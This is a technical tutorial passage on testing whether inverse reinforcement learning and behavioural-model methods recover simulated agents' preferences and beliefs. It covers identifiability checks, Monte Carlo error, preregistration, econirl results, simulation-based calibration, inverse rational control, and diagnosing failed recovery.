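A method can distinguish two preferences only if the agent sometimes has to trade one off against the other. Suppose a study records cyclists choosing between pairs of routes, and one route in each pair always takes 2 minutes longer and climbs 20 metres more. A cyclist who cares only about time, at −1 point per minute, rates that route 2 points lower, and so does a cyclist who cares only about climbing, at −0.1 points per metre. The two make the same choices, so no method can tell them apart. If the study adds pairs in which the quicker route climbs more, the two cyclists will choose differently.

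A preference that never affects an agent's choices cannot be inferred from them. If both routes are always equally scenic, for example, the value of scenery cancels out of the Boltzmann rule. Wilson and Collins make the same point about experiments on people, arguing that a gambling task that offers only gains is unsuitable for studying how gains and losses differ.

Some of these problems are visible before any fitting. *Pre-Estimation Checks*, from the econirl software, lists the conditions that data should meet before a user infers a reward. The most important condition concerns the *rank* of the features, which are the measured properties that the reward depends on, such as minutes and metres. The rank is the number of independent columns in a table of the differences between the options in each choice, with one column per feature. If the rank is below the number of features, some of the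 weights are unidentifiable. In the cyclists' first study, every row is (2, 20), so the rank is 1, but there are two weights to infer.

Full rank is not enough if two features almost always move together. The condition number detects this. It is 1 when the features vary independently and equally, and a high value means that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the weights. The main simulation for one of econirl's methods has a rank of 8 for 8 features and a condition number of 1.37. For tasks with many steps, the checks also cover how many states the agent visited and how often it took each action.

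The simulation should copy the real task, including its flaws. If the simulated environment passes all these checks but the real one does not, a successful recovery test is no evidence that the method works in the real study. Researchers should preferably build the simulation before collecting data, when they can still add the missing choices.

The method should also receive no more information than it would have in the real study. Morris and colleagues list among the common pitfalls a failure to separate the information used to simulate the data from the information available for estimation. Danwitz and colleagues, for example, gave their method the true values of the parameters that control how payouts drift. They report that estimation did not converge when they tried to estimate these parameters as well, and that recovery would probably be worse if a method had to fit all of them.

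### How much data each agent supplies

Each simulated agent should produce as much behaviour as a real participant. The tester should then repeat the simulation with less and more data to see whether a longer study would be worth the cost.

The slot machine study includes such a curve. Its agents learn with a *Kalman filter*, a rule that keeps a running estimate of each machine's payout, μ, and of the uncertainty about it, σ. They then choose by the Boltzmann rule, with the value of each machine set to

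V(a) = μ(a) + φσ(a) + ρI(a)

where I(a) is 1 for the machine the agent chose last time and 0 for the others. The exploration bonus φ measures how much the agent values trying an uncertain machine, and ρ measures how much it favours repeating itself. The method has to recover φ, ρ and β. For 64 simulated agents at each length, the correlations between true and recovered values were:

| Trials per agent | β | φ | ρ |
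|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 150 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Danwitz and colleagues summarise this as a rise from around 0.8 at 100 trials to around 0.93 at 300. The small reversals, such as the fall for β between 200 and 250 trials, are most likely chance, since each row uses only 64 agents. The gain from 300 to 500 trials is small, and longer sessions tire participants, who then become less flexible and repeat themselves more. This would alter ρ, one of the parameters the experiment is meant to measure.

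Danwitz and colleagues consider 100 trials potentially sufficient for studies with many participants and strong effects, but not for small groups or weak effects. They also point out that imperfect recovery limits *test–retest reliability*, the correlation between the same people's estimates on two occasions. They write that this reliability cannot exceed the recovery correlation, even if people's preferences never change. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the limit is lower, at the square of the recovery correlation. For example, a recovery correlation of 0.85 would allow a reliability of at most about 0.72.

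The amount of data needed depends on the other design choices, since a noisy agent needs more trials than a consistent one. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer a *factorial* design, which runs every combination of, say, five noise levels and six record lengths. If that takes too long, the tester can vary one factor at a time from a base case and use the results to predict an untested combination, such as the noisiest agent with the shortest record. The tester can then run that combination to check the prediction.

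### How many repetitions

A simulation uses random numbers, so its scores would differ slightly if the tester ran it again. The *Monte Carlo standard error* measures this variation, and it shrinks as the number of repetitions grows.

Take *coverage*, the share of repetitions in which a method's interval contains the true value. If the true coverage of a 95% interval is 95%, the standard error of the estimate from N repetitions is

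√(0.95 × 0.05 / N)

which is 1.5 percentage points at N = 200 and 0.7 at N = 1,000. An observed coverage of 92% is therefore about two standard errors too low in the first case, which could be bad luck, and more than four in the second, which almost certainly could not. The formula also works in reverse. A tester who wants a standard error of half a point needs 1,900 repetitions, or 10,000 to be safe in the worst case, when the true coverage is 50%.

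The standard error of an average estimate is the standard deviation across repetitions divided by the square root of the number of repetitions. In O'Briant's windy grid, estimates of a payoff whose true value was 0.95 averaged 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.65 over 20 datasets. The standard error is about 0.15, so the method very probably underestimates the payoff, but 20 datasets are too few to measure the bias precisely.

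Few researchers make this calculation. In the review by Morris and colleagues, only four of the 87 simulation studies that reported their number of repetitions justified it. In *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found that 8 of 100 studies justified the number and 77 reported no measure of uncertainty for their scores.

Dropping repetitions in which the method fails to return an answer can distort the results. In the canteen with β = 10, half of the records have no finite estimate. Every remaining record contains at least one sandwich, so the largest possible estimate is 0.46, below the true gap of 0.5. If the tester drops the failed records, the method appears to have a bias that comes entirely from the deletions. In other cases, dropping the hardest datasets makes a method look better than it is. The tester should report how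 many repetitions failed and under which conditions, as only 19 of the 100 psychology studies did. Saving the state of the random-number generator before each repetition lets the tester recreate a failed dataset and find out what went wrong.

### Pass marks set in advance

Danwitz and colleagues note that no general cut-off defines good recovery, because the accuracy a researcher needs depends on the model and the field. The tester should base the pass mark on the planned use. If a study compares two groups whose utility gaps may differ by 0.2, an average error of 0.02 matters little, but an average error of 0.2 could create or hide the entire difference.

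Setting the pass mark before running the simulation matters because simulations are easy to repeat. Suppose a poor method has a 20% chance of passing under any one set of conditions. A tester who tries ten independent sets has an 89% chance of seeing the method pass at least once. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that changing the conditions like this without disclosing it produces overoptimistic conclusions, and recommends preregistration, which means publishing the plan before running the study. Siepe and colleagues provide a template for this, based on ADEMP, and suggest defining acceptable levels of performance in advance.

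*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) quotes an argument by Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper replies that low cost makes selective reporting worse, since researchers can try many versions and report only the one that worked. A later paper by Siepe's group, *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (2026), argues that preregistration helps most with mature methods and less with new ones that are still changing. By that reasoning, a tester can experiment freely while debugging but should fix the design and the pass marks before running the test that will support a claim about real preferences.

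### A worked example: econirl

The econirl software tests its own methods this way. One of them, MCE-IRL, looks for reward weights under which a planning Boltzmann agent would encounter each feature as often as the observed agents did. Its main test, as described in econirl's *MCE-IRL*, has 25 states, 3 actions and 8 features, with 3,000 simulated individuals who each make 100 choices.

In econirl's test, the developers fix the reward weights, the features and the effects of actions before they generate any behaviour. The method receives the behaviour, the features and the effects of actions. It does not receive the true reward, the policy, the value of every state and action, how often the agent visits each state, or the correct behaviour in altered environments. The checks cover the reward, the policy, the values and the regret in those altered environments, and MCE-IRL passed all ten checks.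 Errors in reward and value are calculated after normalising for level and scale. However, the test is lenient because the method works from 300,000 choices, far more than most experiments on people could supply, and does not have to learn how actions affect the environment.

The results for another method, IQ-Learn, show why a test needs pass marks for several scores. IQ-Learn first estimates the long-run value of each action and then works out the reward from those values. On a task with 21 states and 160,000 observed choices, econirl reports:

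| Score | Result | Highest passing value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in choice probabilities | 0.041 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Reward error | 0.381 | 0.1 | Fail |
| State value error | 0.486 | 0.1 | Fail |
| Action value error | 0.481 | 0.1 | Fail |
| Regret after a change in payoffs | 0.012 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Regret after a change in the effects of actions | 0.022 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Regret after a penalty on one action | 0.010 | 0.05 | Pass |

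The method would have passed every check if the test had covered only behaviour and regret, although the recovered reward was badly wrong. According to the econirl documentation, the method's policy happened to do nearly as well as the best one under the particular changes tried. With 81 states and a neural network, IQ-Learn failed every check except the one for regret after a penalty on one action.

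A good design also includes a *negative control*, a case that should fail. If it passes, something is wrong with the scoring. econirl includes one for f-IRL, a method that looks for a reward under which an agent would visit each state as often as the observed agents did. In the main test, the reward depends only on the state, as in the paper that introduced the method. The gap between the highest and lowest recovered rewards was 1.292, and regret was at most about 0.012. In the negative control, the reward also depends on the action. The reported gap was 0.000, meaning that f-IRL returned the same reward everywhere. The run failed the reward-range check, and the developers do not count it as evidence that the method recovers rewards.

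This control shows that the range check can catch a flat reward. A stronger control is one that must fail in theory, whatever the method. For example, the tester could give simulated cyclists a strong taste for scenery and then offer them only equally scenic routes. A method that still recovered the taste would have to be getting the answer from somewhere other than the behaviour, such as a prior that the tester had centred on the true value. (A null agent, which has no taste for scenery at all, is a different check, because there the method has a right answer to find.)

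econirl applies similar reasoning to its own scoring rules. One of its checks uses a tiny dataset that covers only one state out of three and one of the six possible pairs of state and action. The developers set all the other scores to "pass" by hand, and the software must still refuse to treat the result as valid for predicting behaviour in altered environments.

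## Running the matched test and reading the result

In the smallest matched test, the method has to recover a single number, so a tester can work out the expected result by hand and check the simulation against it. The same arithmetic explains many of the patterns in larger tests.

### One weight, worked in full

An agent chooses repeatedly between two routes that are alike except that route A passes one more park than route B. The agent gives each park a weight of w. With β fixed at 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the probability of taking route A as

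P = exp(w) / (exp(w) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

At w = 1, P is 0.73, the same as for the hot meal in the canteen.

If the agent takes route A on k of n occasions, the maximum likelihood estimate is the weight at which P equals the observed share, k/n:

ŵ = log(k / (n − k))

For example, 73 choices of route A out of 100 give an estimate of 0.99.

The standard error follows in two steps. The observed share varies from one simulated record to the next with a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). A small change in the share moves ŵ by 1/(P(1 − P)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

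s = 1 / √(n · P(1 − P))

For models without a simple formula, programs get the same quantity from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means a small standard error. With 100 choices per agent, the formula gives:

| True weight w | P | Standard error | Agents who always choose route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | almost none |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | almost none |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.31 | almost none |
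| 3 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 51% |

Strong preferences are therefore harder to measure than weak ones. An agent with w = 4 takes route B about twice in 100 choices, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate substantially. The estimate is 4.60 if the agent takes route B once, 3.89 if twice, and 3.48 if three times.

An agent that never takes route B has no finite estimate, like the canteen records without a sandwich. This happens to 16% of simulated agents with w = 4 (the last column is P¹⁰⁰). For these agents, a search program will usually stop at a very large number or at the programmer's bound, and Wilson and Collins warn that an estimate at a bound often signals a problem. A few such estimates can dominate an average, so the tester should count these agents separately.

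A Bayesian method avoids infinite estimates because its prior makes very large weights implausible, a point *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) makes about choice precision. The estimate for an agent that always picks the best option therefore depends heavily on the prior.

### What a correlation depends on

Most papers summarise a recovery test by the correlation between true and recovered values. In the one-weight test, the tester can predict it. Write each estimate as ŵ = w + e, where the error e has standard deviation s and is unrelated to w. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true weights across agents. The covariance of w and ŵ is then σ², and the variance of ŵ is σ² + s². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

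r = σ² / (σ · √(σ² + s²)) = σ / √(σ² + s²)

For agents that make 100 choices each and have weights around 1, s is about 0.23. If their true weights have a spread of σ = 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.91. If the spread is 0.2, the expected correlation is 0.66, although the method is equally accurate. This is why simulating too broad a range of utilities inflates the score.

A reader who knows the simulated spread can correct for this by solving the formula for the error:

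s = σ · √(1/r² − 1)

A reported correlation of 0.91 with a simulated spread of 0.5 implies an error of 0.23, which the reader can compare with the spread expected among real people. By the same formula, reaching a correlation of 0.9 when the true spread is only 0.2 requires an error of about 0.10, which takes about 540 choices per agent instead of 100.

Reducing the error takes a lot of data because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of choices. Doubling the data should cut the error by 29%. Helzner measured this in a richer model, in which agents choose among options with uncertain outcomes. Going from 25 to 50 choices reduced the typical error in choice precision by 27%, with a 90% interval of 15% to 39%.

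### What each measure can miss

Even a correlation computed over a realistic range does not reveal some serious faults. The table below compares a method that works with three that do not. All four analyse agents whose weights average 1 with a spread of 0.5, and for simplicity s is 0.23 for every agent. *Bias* is the average of the recovered value minus the true value. The *root-mean-square error* (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between them.

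| Method | Correlation | Bias | RMSE | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 0.91 | 0 | 0.23 | 95% |
| Adds 1 to every estimate | 0.91 | 1 | 1.03 | 1% |
| Moves every estimate halfway to the average | 0.91 | 0 | 0.28 | 90% |
| Reports intervals half as wide as they should be | 0.91 | 0 | 0.23 | 67% |

The error in the method that adds 1 to every estimate shows up in the **bias**. This method ranks the agents as well as the correct method does, but it would greatly overstate how much anyone cares about parks. The error in the method that moves estimates towards the average does not show up, because its overestimates for agents with weak preferences cancel its underestimates for agents with strong ones.

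**RMSE** combines systematic and random error, since its square is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. It is the best single measure of how far off a typical estimate is. However, a few agents can account for most of it. In Helzner's test of choice precision, the RMSE came mostly from the agents with the highest true values, because their exact precision is hard to infer from their behaviour.

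A scatter plot of recovered against true values shows where the errors occur. For the method that moves estimates towards the average, the points lie along a line half as steep as it should be. Estimates average 1.5 for agents with a true weight of 2, and 0.5 for agents with a true weight of 0. A researcher using this method would report half the true difference between two groups. Helzner's plot shows a milder version of this pattern. The bias was close to zero overall, but estimates were too low for the most precise agents and too high for the least precise ones.

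A Bayesian method normally moves its estimates somewhat towards the average, which makes them more accurate. With a prior that matches the simulated agents, the best estimate keeps σ²/(σ² + s²), or 83%, of each agent's distance from the average, so keeping only 50% moves the estimates too far. Keeping 83% lowers the RMSE from 0.23 to 0.21.

**Interval coverage** tests whether the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Only coverage reveals the fault of the method in the last row, whose estimates are as good as the correct method's but whose intervals are too narrow. A researcher who relied on those intervals would treat many chance differences between people as real. Measuring coverage precisely takes many repetitions. In Helzner's test, 45 of 50 intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the true value. That is the expected number, but it is also consistent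 with a true coverage anywhere from 78% to 97%.

**Correlations among recovered parameters** matter when there is more than one weight. Suppose a study offers each cyclist 100 pairs of routes. In 90 pairs, one route is one unit longer and one unit steeper than the other. In the remaining 10, it is one unit longer but equally steep. Choices in the 90 pairs depend only on the sum of the two weights, so only the 10 pairs can separate them. If both weights are close to zero, the sum has a standard error of 0.21, but the weights for length and steepness have standard errors of 0.63 and 0.67. Their errors have a correlation of −0.95 because the sum is estimated more precisely than either weight, so overestimating one usually means underestimating the other.

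If the two weights are unrelated across the simulated cyclists and each has a spread of 0.5, the recovered weights will still have a correlation of about −0.6. In a real study, this would look like a finding that people who mind distance most mind hills least. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating unrelated parameters and checking whether the recovered ones are also unrelated. They say researchers must report any correlation that they can't remove by changing the design or the model.

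They also suggest using the recovery test to calculate statistical power for studies that compare groups. The tester simulates two groups that differ by a plausible amount, recovers everyone's weights, and counts how often the planned statistical test finds the difference. For example, if two groups of 30 people have average weights that differ by 0.2, with a spread of 0.2 within each group, a study using everyone's true weight would find the difference about 97% of the time. With weights recovered from 100 choices per person, it would find the difference about 70% of the time.

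For reward functions in tasks with many steps, the tester uses the reward distances and regret described earlier instead of these scores, but still needs to repeat the simulations and plot the individual results.

### The two-armed bandit

The slot machine study by Wilson and Collins, introduced earlier, shows how these patterns look when an agent learns as it goes. The agent makes 1,000 choices. It keeps an estimate Q of each machine's value, starting from zero, and after each payout r, which is 1 or 0, it updates the estimate for the machine it played:

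Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate, and Q serves as the value in the Boltzmann rule.

For each of 1,000 repetitions, Wilson and Collins drew the learning rate α evenly from 0 to 1 and drew β from an exponential distribution, which they write as Exp(10). They recovered β best in a middle range, from 1 to 10. They also marked every agent with a large error in the recovered α, meaning more than 0.25. These errors were more common when β was below 1 or above 10.

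The one-weight example shows why. An agent that has learned both payout rates, 0.2 and 0.8, sees a difference of 0.6 between the machines, so its choices follow the formula above with w = 0.6β. At β = 0.1, it picks the better machine 51.5% of the time, which is so close to random that its choices barely reflect what it has learned. At β = 10, it picks the worse machine about 2.5 times in 1,000. At β = 20, it does so about 6 times in a million, so nearly everything the method can learn about the agent comes from choices the agent makes before its estimates settle.

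The summary "fairly good agreement" therefore depends on how many agents had a β between 1 and 10, where recovery worked best. Exp(10) could mean an average of 10 or 0.1, but the reported agents with β above 10 make sense only if the average is 10. In that case, about 37% of the agents had a β above 10 and 10% had one below 1, so nearly half were outside that range. Wilson and Collins say this may or may not be a problem, depending on the values of β that fit real people.

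### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian methods return a whole distribution, and a tester should check all of it. A single simulated agent is a poor guide. Suppose an agent with a true weight of 1 happens to take route A on 83 occasions out of 100 instead of the expected 73. With a flat prior, a correct program will report a 95% interval from about 1.06 to 2.11, which misses the true value. A faulty program whose intervals are three times too wide will include it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use a similar example to argue for testing many true values, drawn from the method's own prior. Their procedure, SBC for short, has five steps:

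1. Draw a true weight from the prior.
2. Simulate an agent's behaviour with that weight.
3. Run the method on the behaviour and take a number of random draws from the posterior, for example 99.
4. Count how many of the draws are lower than the true weight. This count is the *rank*, and here it can be anything from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. To see why, suppose we simulate a huge number of agents and keep only those who took route A exactly 73 times. The distribution of their true weights is, by definition, the posterior for an agent who took route A 73 times. Each agent's true weight is therefore a random draw from the same distribution as the program's 99 draws, so it is equally likely to be the lowest of the 100, the second lowest and so on.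 The same is true for any other number of route A choices, so the ranks are uniform overall.

The shape of an uneven histogram points to the kind of error:

| Histogram of ranks | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| U-shaped, with too many very low and very high ranks | The posterior is too narrow, so the true weight often falls outside most of the draws |
| Humped, with too many middle ranks | The posterior is too wide, so the true weight is usually near the middle of the draws |
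| Too many low ranks | The posterior is too high, so most draws exceed the true weight |
| Too many high ranks | The posterior is too low |
| Spikes at both ends only | Successive draws resemble each other instead of being independent |

If the posterior is half as wide as it should be, about 33% of runs fall in the outermost 5% of ranks. If it is twice as wide, fewer than one run in 10,000 falls there. The remedy for spikes at both ends is to *thin* the draws, for example by keeping only every tenth one.

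The histogram also needs enough runs. Talts and colleagues recommend grouping ranks so that each bar contains about 20 runs on average. With 1,000 runs and 100 possible ranks, pairing neighbouring ranks gives 50 bars. If the program is correct, 99% of bars should contain about 10 to 32 runs.

SBC extends the coverage check described above by testing intervals of every width at once, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. They also adapt it to parameters that take only whole numbers, such as how many steps ahead an agent plans. Several draws will then equal the true value, so the tester picks the rank at random from the tied positions.

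### Calibrated but uninformative

A method can produce a flat histogram even if it cannot recover the agent's preferences. For example, a broken program might ignore the behaviour and always return the prior. The true weight and the program's 99 draws would then all come from the prior, so the ranks would be uniform.

Modrák and colleagues show that this weakness of SBC, which many researchers considered unavoidable, comes from ranking only the parameters. They suggest also ranking the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated behaviour under each weight. A correct program still gives a flat histogram, but if the program returns the prior, the behaviour will usually be more probable under the true weight than under most of the draws, so the true weight will rank high too often.

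This catches a program that ignores the data, but not a study whose data contain little information. Helzner gives an example in which the model has three unknown parts: how precisely the agent chooses, how likely it thinks each outcome is, and how much it values each outcome. All three had flat rank histograms in 999 runs, but only choice precision was recovered well. Beliefs and utilities affect the choices only through expected utility, so an agent that thinks a prize is likely and values it moderately behaves almost the same as one that thinks it less likely and values it more. The posterior was well calibrated because it was appropriately wide for both beliefs and utilities.

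Helzner then replaced half of the 50 choices with choices between gambles whose odds the agent knew. In theory, enough varied gambles of this kind identify the utilities without any assumptions about beliefs. With only 25 of them, the intervals for the utilities narrowed by less than 1%.

A tester can detect this problem by measuring *posterior contraction*, which is one minus the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for Bayesian inference with neural networks, lists it among the companions to calibration checks. Contraction is 0 if the behaviour gave no information about the parameter and close to 1 if it determined the parameter almost exactly. In the one-weight example, contraction is about 0.83 when the prior has a spread of 0.5 and 0.43 when it has a spread of 0.2. These values are the squares of the expected correlations, 0.91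 and 0.66, so the two measures give the same information in that example. A tester should therefore report contraction or recovery error alongside the rank histogram.

### Calibration near the real data

SBC averages over the whole prior, which may include many agents unlike the real ones. A method may overestimate weights in one part of the prior and underestimate them in another, and these errors can cancel in the histogram. A fault in a small region of the prior can also affect too few simulations to notice, even if all the real participants are in that region.

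In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose tailoring the check to the data the researcher has collected. The tester fits the model to the real data and draws the "true" parameters from the resulting posterior instead of the prior. For each draw, the tester simulates new data, fits the model to the real and new data together, and ranks the true value among the new posterior draws. The fit includes both datasets because the first posterior serves as the prior for the new data. If the inference is correct, the ranks are again uniform.

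Their first example is a hierarchical model, the kind researchers use to estimate many people's preferences together. It has 50 groups with five observations each, and the group averages vary around an overall average. There are two mathematically equivalent ways to write this model, and both looked correct in 500 runs of ordinary SBC. Säilynoja and colleagues then ran the check on two datasets and found that which version to trust depended on the data. When the groups differed greatly and the observations within each group were similar, one version remained well calibrated, but the other misjudged the overall average and the variation between groups. On a dataset with the opposite pattern, the first version often overestimated the variation between groups.

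Ordinary SBC can also indicate a problem that does not appear in the check around the historical data. This happened in a model of hare and lynx populations, where the difficult cases came from parameter values that the prior allowed but the data ruled out. Avoiding those values also saved time, since 500 runs of the check around the data took 2.5 hours, while 250 runs of ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours.

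The check around the data draws its true values from the posterior being tested. If that posterior wrongly excludes the true region, most simulations will also miss it. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) therefore draws the true values from a widened version of the posterior and varies how wide it is. According to the paper, a pass in the wider region does not cancel a failure in the original one. Another extension, *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026), uses the results of calibration checks to correct an approximate posterior as well as to test it.

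Computing time is the main practical obstacle, because SBC usually requires hundreds of fits. *Amortised* methods nearly remove this obstacle by training a neural network once on simulated data, after which the network returns a posterior for any new dataset almost immediately. Säilynoja and colleagues say the check then takes only a few seconds.

All versions of SBC are matched tests because the simulated behaviour comes from the method's own model. Modrák and colleagues state that SBC cannot detect a difference between that model and the process that generated the real data.

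### Recovering beliefs and rewards together

Beliefs and utilities were hard to separate in Helzner's test because each choice stood alone. An agent that acts over time reveals more, because its beliefs change as it learns what has happened and its actions change with them. *Inverse Rational Control* (IRC) uses these changes to infer both beliefs and utilities from the same behaviour. It assumes that the agent acts rationally given its beliefs, and that it knows the structure of the task and may be wrong only about the parameter values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind about the planner are necessary.

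*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random. The animal cannot see the food, but each box shows one of five colours that give partial information about whether food is present. At each step the animal can wait, move, or press a button to open the box in front of it. Food gives a reward of 1, pressing the button subtracts 0.3, and moving subtracts 0.2 per step. Resting at a spot between the boxes adds 0.2. The animal chooses its actions by the Boltzmann rule with β = 5.

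Wu and colleagues gave the animal false beliefs about the probabilities per time step:

| | True value | Animal's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The animal therefore expects faster changes than really occur. It also thinks that box 1, if left alone, contains food 67% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. Two other parameters, which control the colours, are really 0.40 and 0.60, but the animal assumes they are 0.42 and 0.66.

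The method received 5,000 time steps of colours, locations, rewards and actions, but not the animal's beliefs about whether each box contained food. It used its current parameter estimates to calculate what the animal probably believed at each time step. It then adjusted the parameters to make the animal's actions more probable given those beliefs, and repeated both steps until the estimates settled.

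The recovered parameters were close to the true ones, although Wu and colleagues show the errors only in a chart, without numbers. The errors also formed a pattern. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated animal did, and its cost for pressing the button was higher. These errors offset each other. If an animal thinks a box has a 60% chance of containing food and pressing costs 0.3, it expects to gain 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from a press. An animal that thinks the chance is 70% and has a cost of 0.4 expects the same gain. Timing helps to separate the two, because an animal knows the box is empty after a press, and how long it then waits depends on how quickly it expects new food.

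Wu and colleagues also simulated a second animal with the inferred parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place, and waited about as long between presses. This similarity is weak evidence that the button cost is right, because offsetting errors in beliefs and costs would leave behaviour almost unchanged.

Later tests used a task from neuroscience experiments in which an animal steers through a virtual world to a "firefly" that flashes briefly and then becomes invisible. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, simulated agents with different beliefs about how strongly their controls moved them and how unpredictable the movement was. In a version where agents moved only along a line, the researchers calculated 95% intervals from the curvature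 of the likelihood, as in the one-weight example. These intervals contained the true values "in almost all cases". Correct intervals should miss one time in 20, so checking them would require an exact count over many agents. The recovered parameters in these tests described movement, so the tests provide more evidence about recovering beliefs than about recovering rewards.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in a paper with the same title, extended the method to infer rewards and beliefs in this task when the agent's senses are noisy in ways the observer cannot see. The method samples 50 possible versions of what the agent might have perceived and looks for parameters that explain its actions across all of them. The test used 500 attempts to reach a firefly, each with about 5 to 15 time steps. Kwon and colleagues consider this realistic because subjects in such experiments repeat the task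 hundreds of times. The recovered values lay close to the true ones on a scatter plot, but the paper again gives no error figures. With more attempts, the likelihood became smoother and its peak moved closer to the true parameters.

These results show that IRC can recover beliefs and rewards when its assumptions hold, but they leave its accuracy largely unmeasured. The foraging test used one simulated animal with one set of beliefs and costs, so it cannot show whether the method overestimates the button cost in general or did so only in that dataset. To find out, a tester would need to simulate many animals whose beliefs and costs vary independently, and report the bias, the coverage and the correlation between errors in the beliefs and errors in the costs.

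## Finding out why recovery failed

Poor recovery has several possible causes. The search may have missed the best-fitting utility, the agent may have supplied too little behaviour, or the task may not reveal the parameter however long the agent performs it. The prior may also be too strong, or the code may contain a bug. These causes need different remedies, but a scatter plot of true and recovered values can look the same for all of them. The tester can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

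| Check | What the result indicates |
|---|---|
| Compare the likelihood at the true utility with the likelihood at the estimate | If it is higher at the truth, the search failed. If it is enormously higher at the estimate, suspect a bug |
| Start the search at the truth | If it now finds a better fit than before, the usual search gets stuck |
| Give the method the agent's exact choice probabilities instead of sampled choices | If the error disappears, the method had too little data |
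| Multiply the data by ten | If the error shrinks by about two-thirds, it was sampling error. If it stays, the cause is non-identifiability, a bug or a strong prior |
| Fix the other parameters at their true values, one at a time | If fixing one of them removes the error, the two parameters trade off |
| Add environments | If the error shrinks, the original task contained too little information |

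### Checking the search

Take the agent that chooses between two routes, one of which passes an extra park. Its true weight is 1, and it happens to take the park route 80 times out of 100. The log-likelihood of these choices is

80 · log P + 20 · log(1 − P)

where P is the probability of the park route under a given weight. This comes to −51.3 at the true weight and reaches its peak of −50.0 at a weight of 1.39. The estimate of 1.39 is wrong because the agent's choices were unusual, but the search did its job. The best-fitting weight always fits at least as well as the true one. If the program had returned 3, the log-likelihood would have been −64.9, lower than at the truth, so the search must have stopped before reaching the peak.

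The size of the estimate's advantage is informative too. In a matched test with plenty of data, it averages about half a point per fitted parameter. With one parameter, it exceeds 1.9 in only about 5% of datasets. Now suppose the simulator records the park route as 1, but the method reads 1 as the other route. The method returns −1.39, again with a log-likelihood of −50.0, while the true weight scores −111.3. Chance can't explain an advantage of 61 points, so the simulator and the method must disagree about something. (For a Bayesian method that reports the peak of its posterior, the tester should compare likelihood times prior, because the prior can pull the estimate away from the best-fitting value.)

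Some behavioural models have no formula for the likelihood, so the program has to simulate the model to measure how well it fits. Hübner and Pelzer (2020) point out in *Improving parameter recovery for conflict drift-diffusion models* that the same parameters then get a slightly different score each time. The tester should average several evaluations before concluding that the true parameters fit better than the estimated ones.

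Starting the search at the true parameter values shows whether the search or the data caused the failure. If the search now ends at a better fit, the usual starting points lead to a local peak, where the fit is better than at nearby values but not the best overall. If the search stays near the true values but fits no better than the distant estimate did, the data cannot distinguish the two, and a better search will not help.

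Local peaks occur even in small models. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* gives an example with two parameters, one for working memory and one for the learning rate. The remedy is to run the search from many random starting points and keep the best result. Wilson and Collins suggest plotting the best likelihood found so far against the number of starts, and adding starts until the curve levels off. In the final test, the tester should not start the search from the true values, because they would be unknown in a real study.

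A poor search for the best-fitting parameters can make a model look worse than it is. White, Servant and Logan tested three models of tasks in which irrelevant parts of a display suggest the wrong response. They simulated 100 sets of parameters per model, with sample sizes from 50 to 5,000, and used 20 random starting points in the first stage of each fit. The results looked poor enough that another group excluded all three models from its analysis. Hübner and Pelzer later tested the same models, but chose starting values by evaluating a grid of possibilities and used a different measure of fit. Recovery improved substantially, most of all for the most complex model, which had seven parameters. Because they changed two things at once, the overall improvement does not show how much of the earlier failure was due to the search.

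### Separating scarce data from missing information

The tester can remove sampling error by fitting the method to exact choice probabilities instead of sampled choices. In the park example, the tester would replace the count of 80 with the expected count of 73.1, and a correct method would return a weight of exactly 1. For a task with many steps, the tester supplies the agent's policy in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state. Without the weights, the method would also be fitted to choices in states that a real agent might never reach.

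If this fixes the error, the tester can simulate longer records to find out how much data a real study would need. Ten times as many choices should reduce sampling error by a factor of √10, from 0.23 to 0.07 in the park example. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, use *recoverability* for whether a typical experiment of reasonable size can recover a parameter, so a parameter can be identifiable but not recoverable.

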